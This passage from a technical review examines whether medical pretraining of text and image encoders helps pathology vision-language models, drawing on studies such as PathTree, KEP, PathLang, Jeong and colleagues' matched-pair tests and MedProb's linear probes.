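In direct tests, training text encoders on medical instead of general text has usually changed little. Text training and wording have mattered much more in systems that match images with descriptions without being trained on the task. There are still good reasons to suspect, as He and colleagues did, that the GloVe vectors in PathVQA's baselines represented pathology vocabulary badly because they were learned from general text. Image encoders raise the same doubt.

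### One vector for each word

GloVe vectors come from counts of which words occur near each other. A program goes through a large body of text and counts how often word *j* occurs within a few words of word *i*, with more credit for closer neighbours. This count is *Xᵢⱼ*. Each word gets a vector *w*, a second vector *w̃* for its role as a neighbour, and two single numbers, *b* and *b̃*, that absorb how common the word is. Training adjusts them all to reduce:

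J = Σᵢⱼ f(Xᵢⱼ) (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The sum covers every pair of words that occurs together at least once. Words with similar neighbours, such as "carcinoma" and "adenocarcinoma", get similar vectors because the vectors are fitted to similar counts. The weight *f* is (X/100)^0.75 for counts X below 100 and 1 for higher counts, so rare pairs influence the result less.

A word with several meanings still gets only one vector. To most people a pearl is a jewel, but to a pathologist it is a round whorl of keratin in a squamous cell carcinoma. Suppose that "necklace" occurs near "pearl" 1,000 times in the text and "keratin" 20 times. The weights are then:

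f(1,000) = 1

f(20) = (20/100)^0.75 ≈ 0.30

An error in fitting "necklace" is therefore weighted more than three times as heavily as an equal error in fitting "keratin". "Pearl" also has many other neighbours from jewellery and few from pathology, so its vector mostly reflects jewellery. "Cast" has the same problem. In kidney pathology it means a plug of protein or cells moulded by a tubule, but in general text it more often refers to actors or plaster. Similarly, a tumour's grade describes how abnormal it looks, but most uses of "grade" on the web are about school.

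The rest of the system can partly make up for this. An LSTM also processes the neighbouring words, so it can learn to treat "pearl" differently after "keratin". In pathology questions "grade" nearly always refers to a tumour, so fine-tuning can move its vector towards that meaning. But both methods need training questions that contain the word, and many pathology terms are rare. Learning the vectors from medical text would help with "pearl" but less with "cast", since doctors also write about casts on broken arms.

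### Vectors that depend on the sentence

BERT, which supplied the text encoder in Ma and colleagues' encoder comparison, instead uses context to handle ambiguity. Each word starts with a fixed vector, and attention layers then mix in information from the rest of the sentence. "Pearl" therefore gets one vector in a sentence about keratin and another in a sentence about necklaces.

BERT's pretraining hides about 15% of the words or word pieces in a text, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. The loss for each hidden word or piece is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct one. The model also learns to judge whether one sentence followed another. According to *Visual Question Answering in the Medical Domain* (Canepa, Singh and Sowmya, 2023), BERT's training text was about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words from freely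 available novels. BioBERT learned the same two tasks from about 4.5 billion words of biomedical literature.

A model can use context to identify a word's meaning only if it has learned that meaning. BERT's training data includes Wikipedia articles on pathology, so it has seen some of the field's vocabulary, but far less than a model trained on medical journals.

### How a general vocabulary breaks up medical words

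BERT can process any word, but its vocabulary has only about 30,000 entries, called tokens. Common words have their own token, and software cuts every other word into pieces. It takes the longest token that matches the start of the word, then the longest that matches the start of what remains, and so on. Cutting text up in this way is called tokenization. With BERT's general vocabulary it gives:

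- leukemia → leukemia
- lymphoma → l + ym + ph + oma
- acetyltransferase (a type of enzyme) → ace + ty + lt + ran + sf + eras + e

The pieces are still useful. Many tumour names end in "oma", and the attention layers can learn that these four pieces in this order mean a cancer of lymphocytes, but general text has few examples to learn this from. Hiding one piece of a long word is also a poor training exercise, because the model can often fill it in from the spelling without using the sentence.

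BioBERT still breaks up "lymphoma" because it started from BERT's weights and kept BERT's vocabulary when it continued training on biomedical text. Gu and colleagues instead trained PubMedBERT from random weights, with a new vocabulary built from the abstracts in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. "Lymphoma" and "acetyltransferase" are then single tokens, each with its own starting vector, and none of the training text comes from novels. But the model learns only from research abstracts, which are written differently from pathology reports and contain few questions.

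### Medical text encoders in question answering

TraP-VQA used medical text features on PathVQA. *Transformers in Healthcare* (2023) describes a transformer layer that combines the system's image features, from a convolutional network, with its question features, from a domain-specific language model. Measuring how much the medical text contributed to its score would require comparing it with an otherwise identical version that uses a general text encoder. MedFuseNet, also tested on PathVQA, was more effective with BERT than with XLNet as its text encoder, but both are general models.

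Canepa and colleagues ran a more informative comparison, in radiology. They used VQA-Med 2019, which has 4,200 images, such as CT and MRI scans, and 15,992 questions about the type of scan, its plane, the organ system and any abnormality. Their system joined the image and question features end to end and chose an answer from a list. They tested medical pretraining of the text encoder and of the image encoder separately:

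| Image encoder (VGG-16) pretrained on | Text encoder | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | LSTM with biomedical word vectors | 56 |
| Photographs | BERT | 60 |
| Photographs | BioBERT | 60 |
| Radiology images | BERT | 60 |

Neither kind of medical pretraining helped. The radiology version of the image encoder was pretrained contrastively on over 81,000 images. The only gain came from replacing the LSTM and its biomedical word vectors with BERT, a general model. Medical word vectors therefore weren't enough to make up for a weaker text encoder, but since BERT is also a different and much larger network, the result doesn't prove that sentence context matters more than medical vocabulary.

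The gain came mainly from BERT's better handling of ordinary English. The LSTM version gave the wrong type of answer to about 8% of abnormality questions, and the BERT version made no such mistakes. The LSTM version also answered "yes" when asked what an image had been taken with. With BERT, accuracy rose from 64% to 76% on questions about the type of scan, but only from 6% to 8% on questions about abnormalities.

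Canepa and colleagues think that BioBERT had no advantage because the questions contain so little medical language. Most were probably generated from a few templates, and nearly all the technical terms are in the answers, which this system treats as entries on a list. PathVQA's questions contain many terms such as "coagulative necrosis", so pretraining on medical text might help more there. The scoring may also hide some benefits. One answer, "pulmonary embolism", got no credit because the reference answer was "PE", the usual abbreviation.

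### Changing the image encoder or the text encoder

In pathology, the most direct comparison of image and text pretraining is in slide classification. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Text-guided Representation Learning in Hierarchical Classification for Pathological Whole Slide Image*, built PathTree, which uses written descriptions to help classify slides. They arranged the possible diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups to specific diseases, and wrote a description of the tissue for each point in the tree. At least two pathology experts checked the descriptions. A frozen text encoder turns the descriptions into vectors, and a small trained network passes information between neighbouring points. A frozen image encoder and trained attention layers produce a vector for the slide. PathTree then chooses the disease whose description vector is most similar to the slide vector.

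The team tested PathTree on 1,189 frozen lung sections in seven classes, 10,618 prostate biopsies in six classes and 547 breast slides in seven classes. PathTree normally uses both of PLIP's encoders, so the team replaced only the image encoder first, then only the text encoder. The table gives the AUCs in percent.

| Part replaced | Encoder | Pretraining data | Lung | Prostate | Breast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
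| Image | Small vision transformer | Labelled photographs | 82.90 | 84.37 | 74.53 |
| Image | CLIP | Web pictures and captions | 85.97 | 83.75 | 74.47 |
| Image | KimiaNet | Labelled pathology images | 84.03 | 84.47 | 74.60 |
| Image | PathDino | Pathology images | 86.07 | 89.05 | 79.79 |
| Image | CONCH | Pathology images and captions | 87.93 | 89.94 | 85.60 |
| Text | BERT | General text | 87.87 | 87.30 | 81.34 |
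| Text | CLIP | Web pictures and captions | 87.99 | 87.31 | 81.28 |
| Text | BioBERT | Biomedical text | 87.53 | 87.26 | 82.33 |
| Text | CONCH | Pathology images and captions | 87.89 | 87.37 | 81.86 |
| None | PLIP for both | Pathology images and captions | 88.49 | 87.39 | 81.81 |

Averaged over the three datasets, scores range from 80.6% to 87.8% across image encoders, but only from 85.5% to 85.9% across text encoders. BioBERT beat BERT on breast slides but was slightly worse on lung and prostate. These differences are too small to mean much, because the standard errors in the text comparison are around 2 to 4 points for lung and breast.

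CLIP and PLIP give the fairest comparison, since PLIP is a fine-tuned version of CLIP. Replacing CLIP's image encoder with PLIP's raised the AUC by 4.5 points on average, while replacing the text encoder raised it by 0.4. Part of the first gain may come from pairing PLIP's image encoder with its own text encoder, since the two were trained together. Joint training can't be essential, though, because CONCH's image encoder did even better on average with PLIP's text encoder.

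PathTree would probably work with quite poor text vectors. With seven diseases, its tree has 13 descriptions, so the text encoder only has to produce 13 distinct vectors, which training on labelled slides can then link to the right visual patterns. Li and colleagues found that the wording of the descriptions hardly mattered. Replacing a pathologist's description with "an image of" and the name of the disease lowered the AUC by 1.3 points on lung, 0.2 on prostate and 1.5 on breast. A VQA system has to answer thousands of different questions, many containing terms that are rare in its training data, so these results may understate how much a medical text encoder would help.

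### Teaching synonyms and disease features

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge-enhanced Visual-Language Pretraining for Computational Pathology*, trained a text encoder to recognize, for example, that two names refer to the same disease or that a description of keratin pearls probably belongs with squamous cell carcinoma. Predicting hidden words doesn't teach a model these links directly. Their method, KEP, starts with 50,470 pieces of text about 4,718 diseases, taken from textbooks, websites and OncoTree, a classification of cancers. Each text is a disease's name or synonym, its definition, or a description of its tissue or cells.

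The text encoder has PubMedBERT's architecture. In each training step it processes eight texts for each of 32 diseases. For disease *i*, software calculates two similarities:

- S⁺ᵢ measures how well the disease's own texts hold together. For each text, the software finds the least similar text about the same disease, and S⁺ᵢ is the highest of these minimum values.
- S⁻ᵢ is the highest similarity between any text about the disease and any text about another disease.

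With *n* diseases in the step, the loss is:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp[(S⁻ᵢ − S⁺ᵢ)/τ])

The temperature τ is 0.04. If S⁺ is 0.5 and S⁻ is 0.6, the loss is log(1 + e²·⁵), or 2.58, because a text about another disease is too close. Swapping the two values lowers the loss to 0.08.

Under S⁺, only one text about a disease has to be reasonably close to all the others. Requiring every pair to be close could drive training towards a poor solution, because a disease's name and a description of its cells may have no words in common, while descriptions of two types of breast cancer can be almost identical.

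Zhou and colleagues then trained this text encoder together with an image encoder on captioned pathology images, using the usual contrastive loss. Training on noisy captions could erase what the text encoder had learned about diseases, so they kept a frozen copy. A second contrastive loss keeps the trained encoder's vector for each caption close to the frozen copy's.

They tested these steps separately, always starting from CLIP's image encoder. One task was to classify colon tissue without labelled examples, scored by F1 (a measure of classification accuracy). The other was to find a caption about a disease, given the disease's name.

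| Initial text encoder | Frozen copy | Colon tissue, median F1 (%) | First caption found is correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | None | 48.6 | 16.1 |
| PubMedBERT | PubMedBERT | 48.4 | 3.4 |
| Disease-trained | None | 53.0 | 27.0 |
| Disease-trained | Disease-trained | 56.3 | 40.9 |

The disease training helped on both tasks, and a medical vocabulary can't explain the gain, since every version starts from PubMedBERT or its architecture. The gain in finding captions is less surprising, because the encoder had practised linking names to descriptions. The captions and disease texts both came from public educational material, so some wording may overlap. The gain on colon tissue is better evidence that the training helps with images.

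On colon tissue, changing the text side had about as much effect as changing the image side. With PubMedBERT as the text encoder, F1 rose from 48.6% to 55.3% when training started from BiomedCLIP's image encoder, which has finer patches as well as medical pretraining. PathTree's result was different, probably because it trains on labelled slides. Without labels, a model has only the written name to connect an image to a diagnosis, so errors in the text vector directly affect the classification.

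Zhou and colleagues also classified each set of images with 100 random combinations of synonym and sentence template, and report that KEP's scores generally varied less than PLIP's. The colon results in the table are an exception. There, the full method raised the typical score but also made the scores vary more, with the middle half spanning 10.5 points, compared with 6.9 for plain PubMedBERT.

### The same slides in different words

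*PathLang* (Cheng, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested sensitivity to wording on a larger scale, changing only the text for each diagnosis and keeping the slides and correct labels fixed. Six board-certified pathologists drafted and checked the wordings. For lymph nodes with cancer, the wordings included "metastatic carcinoma involving lymph node" and "nodal metastatic carcinoma".

Nine models that match images with text were tested. Eight were pathology models, including PLIP, Quilt-Net and CONCH, and the ninth was BiomedCLIP. For each slide, software averaged the vectors of some or all of the patches and chose the diagnosis whose text vector was most similar to that average. None of the models had further training on the task.

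The table shows how far each model's accuracy moved between its best and worst result with five equivalent wordings, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Smallest change | Median change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon16 | Cancer in lymph nodes, 2 classes | 3.0 (KEEP) | 18.5 | 21.9 (Patho-CLIP) |
| Camelyon17 | Extent of cancer in lymph nodes, 4 classes | 21.3 (Patho-CLIP) | 42.5 | 57.1 (BiomedCLIP) |
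| PANDA | Prostate cancer grade, 6 classes | 4.7 (PLIP) | 13.5 | 16.8 (BiomedCLIP) |
| TCGA brain slides | Type of brain tumour, 2 classes | 6.9 (PathGen-CLIP) | 13.0 | 33.9 (Quilt-Net) |
| UniToPatho | Colorectal polyps, 6 classes | 4.7 (MUSK) | 35.8 | 43.0 (Patho-CLIP) |

The median change across all 45 combinations of model and dataset is about 19 points, far more than most gains from medical pretraining in question answering.

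On Camelyon16, Quilt-Net scored 40.2% with two of the five wordings and 59.8% with another. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if the model labeled every slide cancerous with one wording and every slide normal with another. Neither Quilt-Net nor BiomedCLIP gave any slide the same label with all five wordings. So the wording probably changed which label the model favored for nearly all slides, not just borderline ones.

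The models were also weak to begin with. With one standard description per class, the best accuracy on Camelyon16 was 63.9%, and calling every slide normal would score about 60%. A model that can barely separate two classes gives them similar scores, so a small change in a text vector can easily change the predicted label. The large swings may therefore come partly from poor slide features, not only from poor handling of synonyms. Stability doesn't imply accuracy either, since CONCH gave the same label with all five wordings for 72% of Camelyon16 slides but was only 40% to 44% accurate.

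For the accuracy figures, Cheng and colleagues used the test labels to choose the best way of combining patches for each model and dataset, which makes the scores somewhat too high. The instability doesn't depend on this choice. When they averaged all the patches, the five wordings agreed less than chance would predict in 35 of the 45 combinations.

Longer descriptions didn't reliably improve accuracy. On Camelyon17, CONCH's accuracy was 12% with a short description, 67% with a long one and 46% with one written like a clinical report, whereas KEEP did best with a medium-length description. Averaging the vectors of nine wordings didn't reliably improve accuracy either. On the same dataset, it raised MUSK's accuracy from 27% for a typical single wording to 60%, but lowered PathGen-CLIP's from 30% to 8%.

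KEEP, a later model from some of the researchers behind KEP, is also trained using disease knowledge. It had the highest average accuracy over the five wordings and five datasets, at about 48%, followed by PathGen-CLIP at around 42%. This is consistent with teaching synonyms being helpful, although the models differ in many other ways. However, KEEP's accuracy on Camelyon17 was only 12% with one of the wordings, compared with between 57% and 67% with the other four.

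*PathLang* tests image-text matching and leaves out systems that generate answers. Its results don't carry over directly to VQA, because a VQA system built on CONCH's or PLIP's image encoder usually discards the matching text encoder and passes the question to a different language model. That model has already handled many phrasings of the same request, and fine-tuning on pathology questions may make it even less sensitive to wording, as training on labelled slides seems to have done for PathTree. To test this, researchers would need to ask a VQA system each question in several wordings that pathologists consider equivalent and count how often the answer changes.

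## Adapting large general vision-language models to medicine

Developers usually make a medical VLM by taking a general VLM, or parts of one, and training it further on medical images and text. Researchers comparing medical VLMs with the general models they were built from have mostly found small or inconsistent differences on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, including PathVQA's. The models with the clearest gains on PathVQA were trained on its own questions.

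### Captions, instructions and rewards

LLaVA-Med, a Microsoft model from 2023, went through the two basic stages. Its starting point was LLaVA, in which a projector connects CLIP's image encoder to a general language model. For the first stage, called alignment, the developers used 600,000 pictures with captions from biomedical articles. They froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the projector. Given a picture and a request to describe it, the model has to reproduce the caption, and the loss is:

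L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | image, request, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here *yₜ* is the *t*-th token of the caption. If the model gives the token "necrosis" a probability of 0.5 where it occurs in the caption, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.05 it adds 3.0. The projector learns to produce vectors that lead the language model to the right words, but the language model itself learns no new medicine at this stage.

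The second stage teaches the model to follow instructions. The loss has the same form, but the target text is now the answer to a question, and training updates the language model's weights as well as the projector's. LLaVA-Med had 60,000 training samples for this stage, covering chest X-rays, CT, MRI, tissue under the microscope and gross specimens. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and article text without access to the images, so the answers can't draw on visual details that the text left out.

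Quilt-LLaVA was trained in the same stages on pathology material. GPT-4 wrote about 107,000 question-answer pairs from the narration of teaching videos. Lecturers tend to move the cursor over the feature they are discussing, so software could use the cursor's position to link their words to part of the image. Ordinary captions seldom show which part of an image they describe.

PathChat's developers had also adapted the image encoder before the instruction stage, for which they used about 457,000 samples with nearly a million question-answer turns. *A Clinical-Grade Agentic and Generative AI-driven Copilot for Human Pathology* (2025) reports over a million samples and nearly 5.5 million turns for PathChat's successor, PathChat+.

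Models that answer questions about whole slides need an extra component, because a language model can't take in the features of every patch. *ALPaCA* describes a system that joins CONCH to the language model Llama 3.1 through an adaptor that condenses the patch features. Its developers trained it first on descriptions of 35,913 slides and then on 341,051 question-answer pairs. They tried six adaptors, and the best system combined two of them, one that extracts local detail relevant to the question and one that summarises the slide more broadly.

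Patho-R1 adds reinforcement learning. Its developers started with Qwen2.5-VL, a general VLM, and trained it on 3.5 million pathology images with text, then on 500,000 examples of written-out reasoning. Up to this point the model learns by copying reference text, so the loss penalises a correct answer if it is in different words. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes several answers to the same question, and a program gives each one a reward, *rᵢ*. A simple reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Group relative policy optimization, one of the two methods used for Patho-R1, then calculates:

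Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where *r̄* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive *A* more probable and the others less so. If one answer in four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. The correct answer then gets an *A* of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, and the other method, DAPO, skips such questions.

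A reward based only on the final answer also reinforces lucky guesses. In the example from *See, Measure, and Reason*, Patho-R1 miscounted nuclei but still chose the correct answer, so such a reward would have reinforced the faulty count.

### What general models have already learned

Developers train most current general VLMs on huge collections of web pages and documents, which may include medical figures and text, so "natural-image pretraining" doesn't describe these models well. The term does fit DINOv3 and the ImageNet encoders in PathVQA's 2020 baselines.

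General and medical models are known to share some sources of training data. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* that open text collections commonly used to pretrain general models, such as the Pile and S2ORC, often include PubMed articles. PubMed is also the main source of training data for almost all the medical models they tested. Some of PLIP's pathology images came from LAION, a web collection made for training general models.

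When developers don't disclose a model's training data, outsiders can only infer the overlap. A company that collects much of the public web will probably collect open-access journals, and PathVQA's images and answers have been online for years. But outsiders can't tell how many medical figures remained after filtering, or whether the model learned from them together with their captions. A high score on medical questions doesn't prove overlap, because the model might reason from text or exploit flaws in the questions.

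Comparing a current general VLM with its medical version measures the effect of additional medical training on a model that may already have had a good deal of it, rather than the effect of replacing everyday photographs with medical images. For a developer deciding whether to pay for the additional training, its effect is the more useful of the two to know.

### The first careful test of matched pairs

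Jeong and colleagues tested two matched pairs of VLMs, each consisting of a medically adapted model and the general model from which it was made. The pairs were LLaVA-Med with LLaVA and Med-Flamingo with OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo has 9 billion weights, and Med-Flamingo was further trained on medical textbooks and articles. The developers of both medical models had already compared them with their general versions, but without adjusting the prompt for each model or testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

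Trivial changes to a prompt's format can strongly affect a model's answers. Jeong and colleagues randomly generated ten formats, with different headings, punctuation and option labels, and added one of their own. They also drew ten sets of three worked examples from the training questions. For each model, they tried all 110 combinations of format and examples on up to 500 validation questions and used the best one for the test. When the prompt contained no examples, they chose among the 11 formats.

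They tested significance with the bootstrap, drawing questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until they had a set of the original size. They then subtracted the other model's accuracy on that set from the medical model's, and repeated the process 10,000 times. The medical model wins if the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero and loses if they are all below zero. Otherwise, the models tie.

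The test used closed questions, whose possible answers are fixed in advance, from eight datasets: PathVQA, the radiology sets VQA-RAD and SLAKE, and five medical subjects from MMMU, a collection of university-level questions with images. An extended version of the study, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), added fine-tuning on PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE.

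| Setting | Comparisons | Medical model won | Tie | General model won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 16 | 1 (6.3%) | 12 (75.0%) | 3 (18.8%) |
| Three examples in the prompt | 16 | 1 (6.3%) | 13 (81.3%) | 2 (12.5%) |
| After fine-tuning | 6 | 1 (16.7%) | 4 (66.7%) | 1 (16.7%) |

Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison using two common shortcuts, giving both models the medical model's preferred prompt and counting any difference in accuracy as a win. This raised the medical VLMs' win rate without examples from 6.3% to 62.5%. In one pair of text-only models, the preferred prompts differed mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer", but using the medical model's prompt for both raised its win rate on medical knowledge questions from 0% to 54.5%.

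The many ties are weaker evidence than they seem, because each MMMU subject had only 25 test questions. If two models disagree on 40% of the questions, a set of 25 can reliably detect only differences of about 25 points. Ten of the 16 comparisons in each of the first two rows used sets this small, so a tie was likely even if medical training helped considerably. PathVQA is a much better test because it has 3,391 closed questions, enough to detect a difference of about two points under the same assumption. Before fine-tuning, the accuracies within each pair were still mostly similar on PathVQA.

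After fine-tuning, a medical model beat its general counterpart only once, when Med-Flamingo scored 3.5 points higher than OpenFlamingo on PathVQA. This shows that medical pretraining can help even when both models are then fine-tuned on the same pathology questions. Part of the gain may come from familiar material, since Med-Flamingo had trained on about 0.8 million textbook images and a third of PathVQA's images come from textbooks. LLaVA-Med tied with LLaVA on two of the three datasets and scored lower on the third.

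Jeong and colleagues caution that their fine-tuning percentages are weak evidence about medical VLMs in general, because they cover only two model pairs and three question sets. They also updated only some of the weights, or small matrices added to the model, and full fine-tuning might give different results. They did not test open-ended questions, where better image encoders and caption pretraining had helped most on PathVQA.

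In the same study, medical training was more useful to text-only models. After fine-tuning on exam-style questions, medical language models beat their general versions in 53.8% of comparisons and never lost, but the average gain was 1.6 points. On questions about real clinical notes, 90.7% of comparisons were ties.

### Reading answers from frozen models

A model may fail a test because it lacks the relevant information or because it has the information but doesn't turn it into a usable answer. To separate these possibilities, *MedProb* (Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios, 2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal features of frozen VLMs and applied it to 14 matched pairs.

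For each question, the VLM processes the image, the question and the answer options. Each layer produces a vector for every token, and the vector for the last token, *h*, can contain information from everything before it. The probe turns *h* into a probability for each option:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training sets the weights *W* and *b* from up to 1,000 questions with known answers and leaves the VLM unchanged. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained one probe per layer and used validation questions to pick the best layer for the test. The probe is linear, so a high score means a weighted sum of the features can separate the answers. A low score doesn't prove the information is missing, because the model may store it in a form a linear probe can't detect.

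The table gives their difference in probe accuracy for each pair, averaged over PathVQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. A positive number is supposed to mean that the medical model did better. The last column is based on their descriptions of how accuracy changes from layer to layer.

| General model | Medical version | Difference as published (points) | Stronger in the deeper layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | MedGemma-4B | −4.92 | Medical |
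| Gemma-27B | MedGemma-27B | −0.95 | Close |
| OpenFlamingo-9B | Med-Flamingo-9B | −1.93 | Medical |
| InternVL3-1B | BioMed-InternVL3-1B | +2.36 | General |
| LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-Med-7B | +0.17 | Close |
| Llama-3.2-11B | BioMed-Llama-3.2-11B | −2.30 | Medical |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | BioMed-Qwen2-VL-2B | +0.05 | General |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | MedVLThinker-3B | +2.16 | General |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MedVLThinker-7B | +1.15 | General |
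| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | MedVLThinker-32B | +1.65 | General |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | MediX-R1-2B | +11.31 | General |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | MedMO-4B | −1.65 | Medical |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MedMO-8B | −0.19 | Close |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | MediX-R1-30B | +3.72 | General |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the general model was better in six pairs. They identify only MediX-R1, which its developers adapted by reinforcement learning, as a clear success. But the signs in their table are almost certainly reversed, because in all eleven pairs where one model is stronger in the deeper layers, the published sign indicates that the other is stronger.

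The scores for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen pair confirm the problem. The general model's probe scored 87.5% on SLAKE and 88.6% on VQA-RAD, and the medical model's scored 85.8% and 86.3%. To lead by 1.65 points on average, the medical model would have needed about 95% on PathVQA, but no model's probe in the main comparison scored above 88.4% on that dataset. If the signs are reversed, the medical model was better in six pairs and the general model in eight, and MediX-R1-2B trailed its general version by 11.31 points.

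The broader conclusion that medical training doesn't consistently improve probe accuracy holds with either set of signs. Without MediX-R1-2B, the other 13 differences average only 0.05 points. The choice of signs does change the result for reinforcement learning, from the largest gain to the largest loss.

A lower linear-probe score may not mean worse answers, because reinforcement learning trains a model to answer well, not to keep its features easy for a linear probe to read. When prompted normally, MediX-R1-30B answered 73.0% of PathVQA questions correctly, compared with 61.2% for Qwen3-VL-30B. However, MediX-R1-30B's training data included 19,600 PathVQA questions.

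Medical training can also look far more valuable than it is when the general model fails to give readable answers. On OmniMedVQA, a set of four-choice questions about many kinds of medical image, prompting gave scores of 6.0% for the general model, Qwen3-VL-30B, and 76.0% for the medical model, MediX-R1-30B. Guessing would score 25%, so the general model's replies must often have been unusable. The probes scored 88.0% for the general model and 65.0% for the medical one.

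### The PathVQA results

For PathVQA, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used 500 yes/no questions, split about evenly between the two answers. The table gives the scores for pairs that allow at least one direct comparison. The probe scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MedVLThinker-7B are averages over the last ten layers, and the other probe scores are for the selected layer.

| General and medical model | Medical model trained on PathVQA | Prompted, general (%) | Prompted, medical (%) | Probe, general (%) | Probe, medical (%) |
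|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, Med-Flamingo | No | 53.0 | 41.8 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-27B, MedGemma-27B | No | 62.0 | 36.4 | 87.0 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, BioMed-Llama | No | 59.8 | – | 86.2 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MedVLThinker-7B | No | 62.4 | 64.6 | 82.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, MedMO-4B | Yes | 54.6 | 69.4 | 85.8 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MedMO-8B | Yes | 58.6 | 67.8 | 86.2 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-30B, MediX-R1-30B | Yes | 61.2 | 73.0 | 85.8 | – |

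With normal prompting, the three medical models trained on PathVQA beat their general versions by 9 to 15 points. Of the other medical models, MedVLThinker-7B gained 2.2 points, while Med-Flamingo and MedGemma-27B did much worse than their general versions. The three models' gains may therefore come from training on PathVQA's style of question rather than from broader knowledge of pathology.

MedGemma's score of 36.4% is surprisingly low, given that its training data included about 32.6 million tissue patches. This is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that many replies were unusable or that the prompt produced a systematic error. Med-Flamingo's 11-point deficit probably has a similar cause, since its PathVQA accuracy was close to OpenFlamingo's when Jeong and colleagues chose the best prompt for each model.

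The probe scores of a medical model and its general version differ by at most 2.2 points, or 11 answers out of 500, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested three general models on three new samples of PathVQA questions. Average probe accuracy rose from 84.6% in the main results to 87.1% for LLaVA, from 86.2% to 89.9% for Llama, and from 86.2% to 91.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These changes are larger than the differences between the medical models and their general versions, so the PathVQA probe scores can't be used to rank one against the other.

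A larger doubt is whether the PathVQA probe uses the image at all. Nourbakhsh and colleagues interpret scores above 80% as a sign that general models already contain rich knowledge of pathology images but fail to express it. To check that the probes used the images, they retrained them with every image replaced by a black one. On SLAKE, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 67.2% for Llama and from 84.1% to 67.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. On VQA-RAD, it fell by about seven points. Mismatched images gave similar results. But they report these checks only for the two radiology sets, not for PathVQA.

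The check matters most for PathVQA, because one model from He, Wei and colleagues answered its yes/no questions almost as well without the image as with it. A probe trained on 1,000 labelled examples could learn to detect the odd wording of the swapped "no" questions from the language model's features, and so score about 86% while using little information about the tissue.

Other results in *MedProb* are consistent with this explanation. Probes trained on PathVQA scored only 53% to 57% on the radiology sets, and probes trained on other medical questions scored 54% to 63% on PathVQA. Nourbakhsh and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to visual patterns specific to pathology, but patterns specific to PathVQA's wording would have the same effect. In one example, a prompted model correctly recognised lung tissue while its probe got the question wrong. None of this proves that the probe ignores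 the image. Testing it on PathVQA with black images would be much better evidence.

The probe's lead over normal prompting also depends on its training examples. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two VLMs on PathVQA's training questions, the VLMs' own answers became about as accurate as the probe's. So the large gap in the table for PathVQA may come mostly from training on labelled questions.

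### Specialists against general models

Developers of pathology VLMs usually compare them with well-known general models that differ in size and training data. These comparisons can help a buyer choose between finished systems, but they can't isolate the effect of medical training.

In 2024, PathChat's developers reported that it did better than GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time. It was more accurate on multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, and pathologists generally preferred its answers to open-ended questions. Other specialists have since won similar contests:

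- *CPath-Omni* (2024) reports that its pathology VLM beat GPT-4V and other general models on PathMMU, and even exceeded the human score.
- *Efficient and Comprehensive Feature Extraction in Large Vision-Language Model for Pathology Analysis* (2024) reports that OmniPath beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on part of its own test set. When asked to locate objects in the images, such as cancer nuclei inside blood vessels, the two general models gave results that were "nearly unusable".
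- The PathChat+ paper reports that the model substantially outperformed the original PathChat, leading general models and other pathology models.

These results are good evidence that the specialist models worked better on those tests. But PathChat and GPT-4V differed in their image encoders, language models and instruction data, so comparing them can't show which of these mattered. A specialist model also has an advantage on test items from its own developers' data, because the items match its training data in format and style. OmniPath had this advantage, and many general chat models have had little training in locating cells.

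Large open general models had become fairly strong on pathology questions by the start of 2025. *PathVLM-Eval* tested over 60 VLMs on PathMMU, and the general model Qwen2-VL-72B averaged 64.0%. This average somewhat overstates the model's performance because it gives small subsets of 229 to 281 questions the same weight as full sets of 1,805 to 3,068, on which the model scored between 55% and 61%.

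GPT-5.4, a much newer general model though no longer OpenAI's latest, scored 71.1% on PathVQA in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026). LLaVA-Med had scored 91.5% on PathVQA's yes/no questions in 2023, but only after fine-tuning on the training questions, so its 20-point lead doesn't show that it interprets tissue better. GPT-5.4 did much better than the smaller general models in *MedProb*, which scored about 50% to 63%, also without such fine-tuning.

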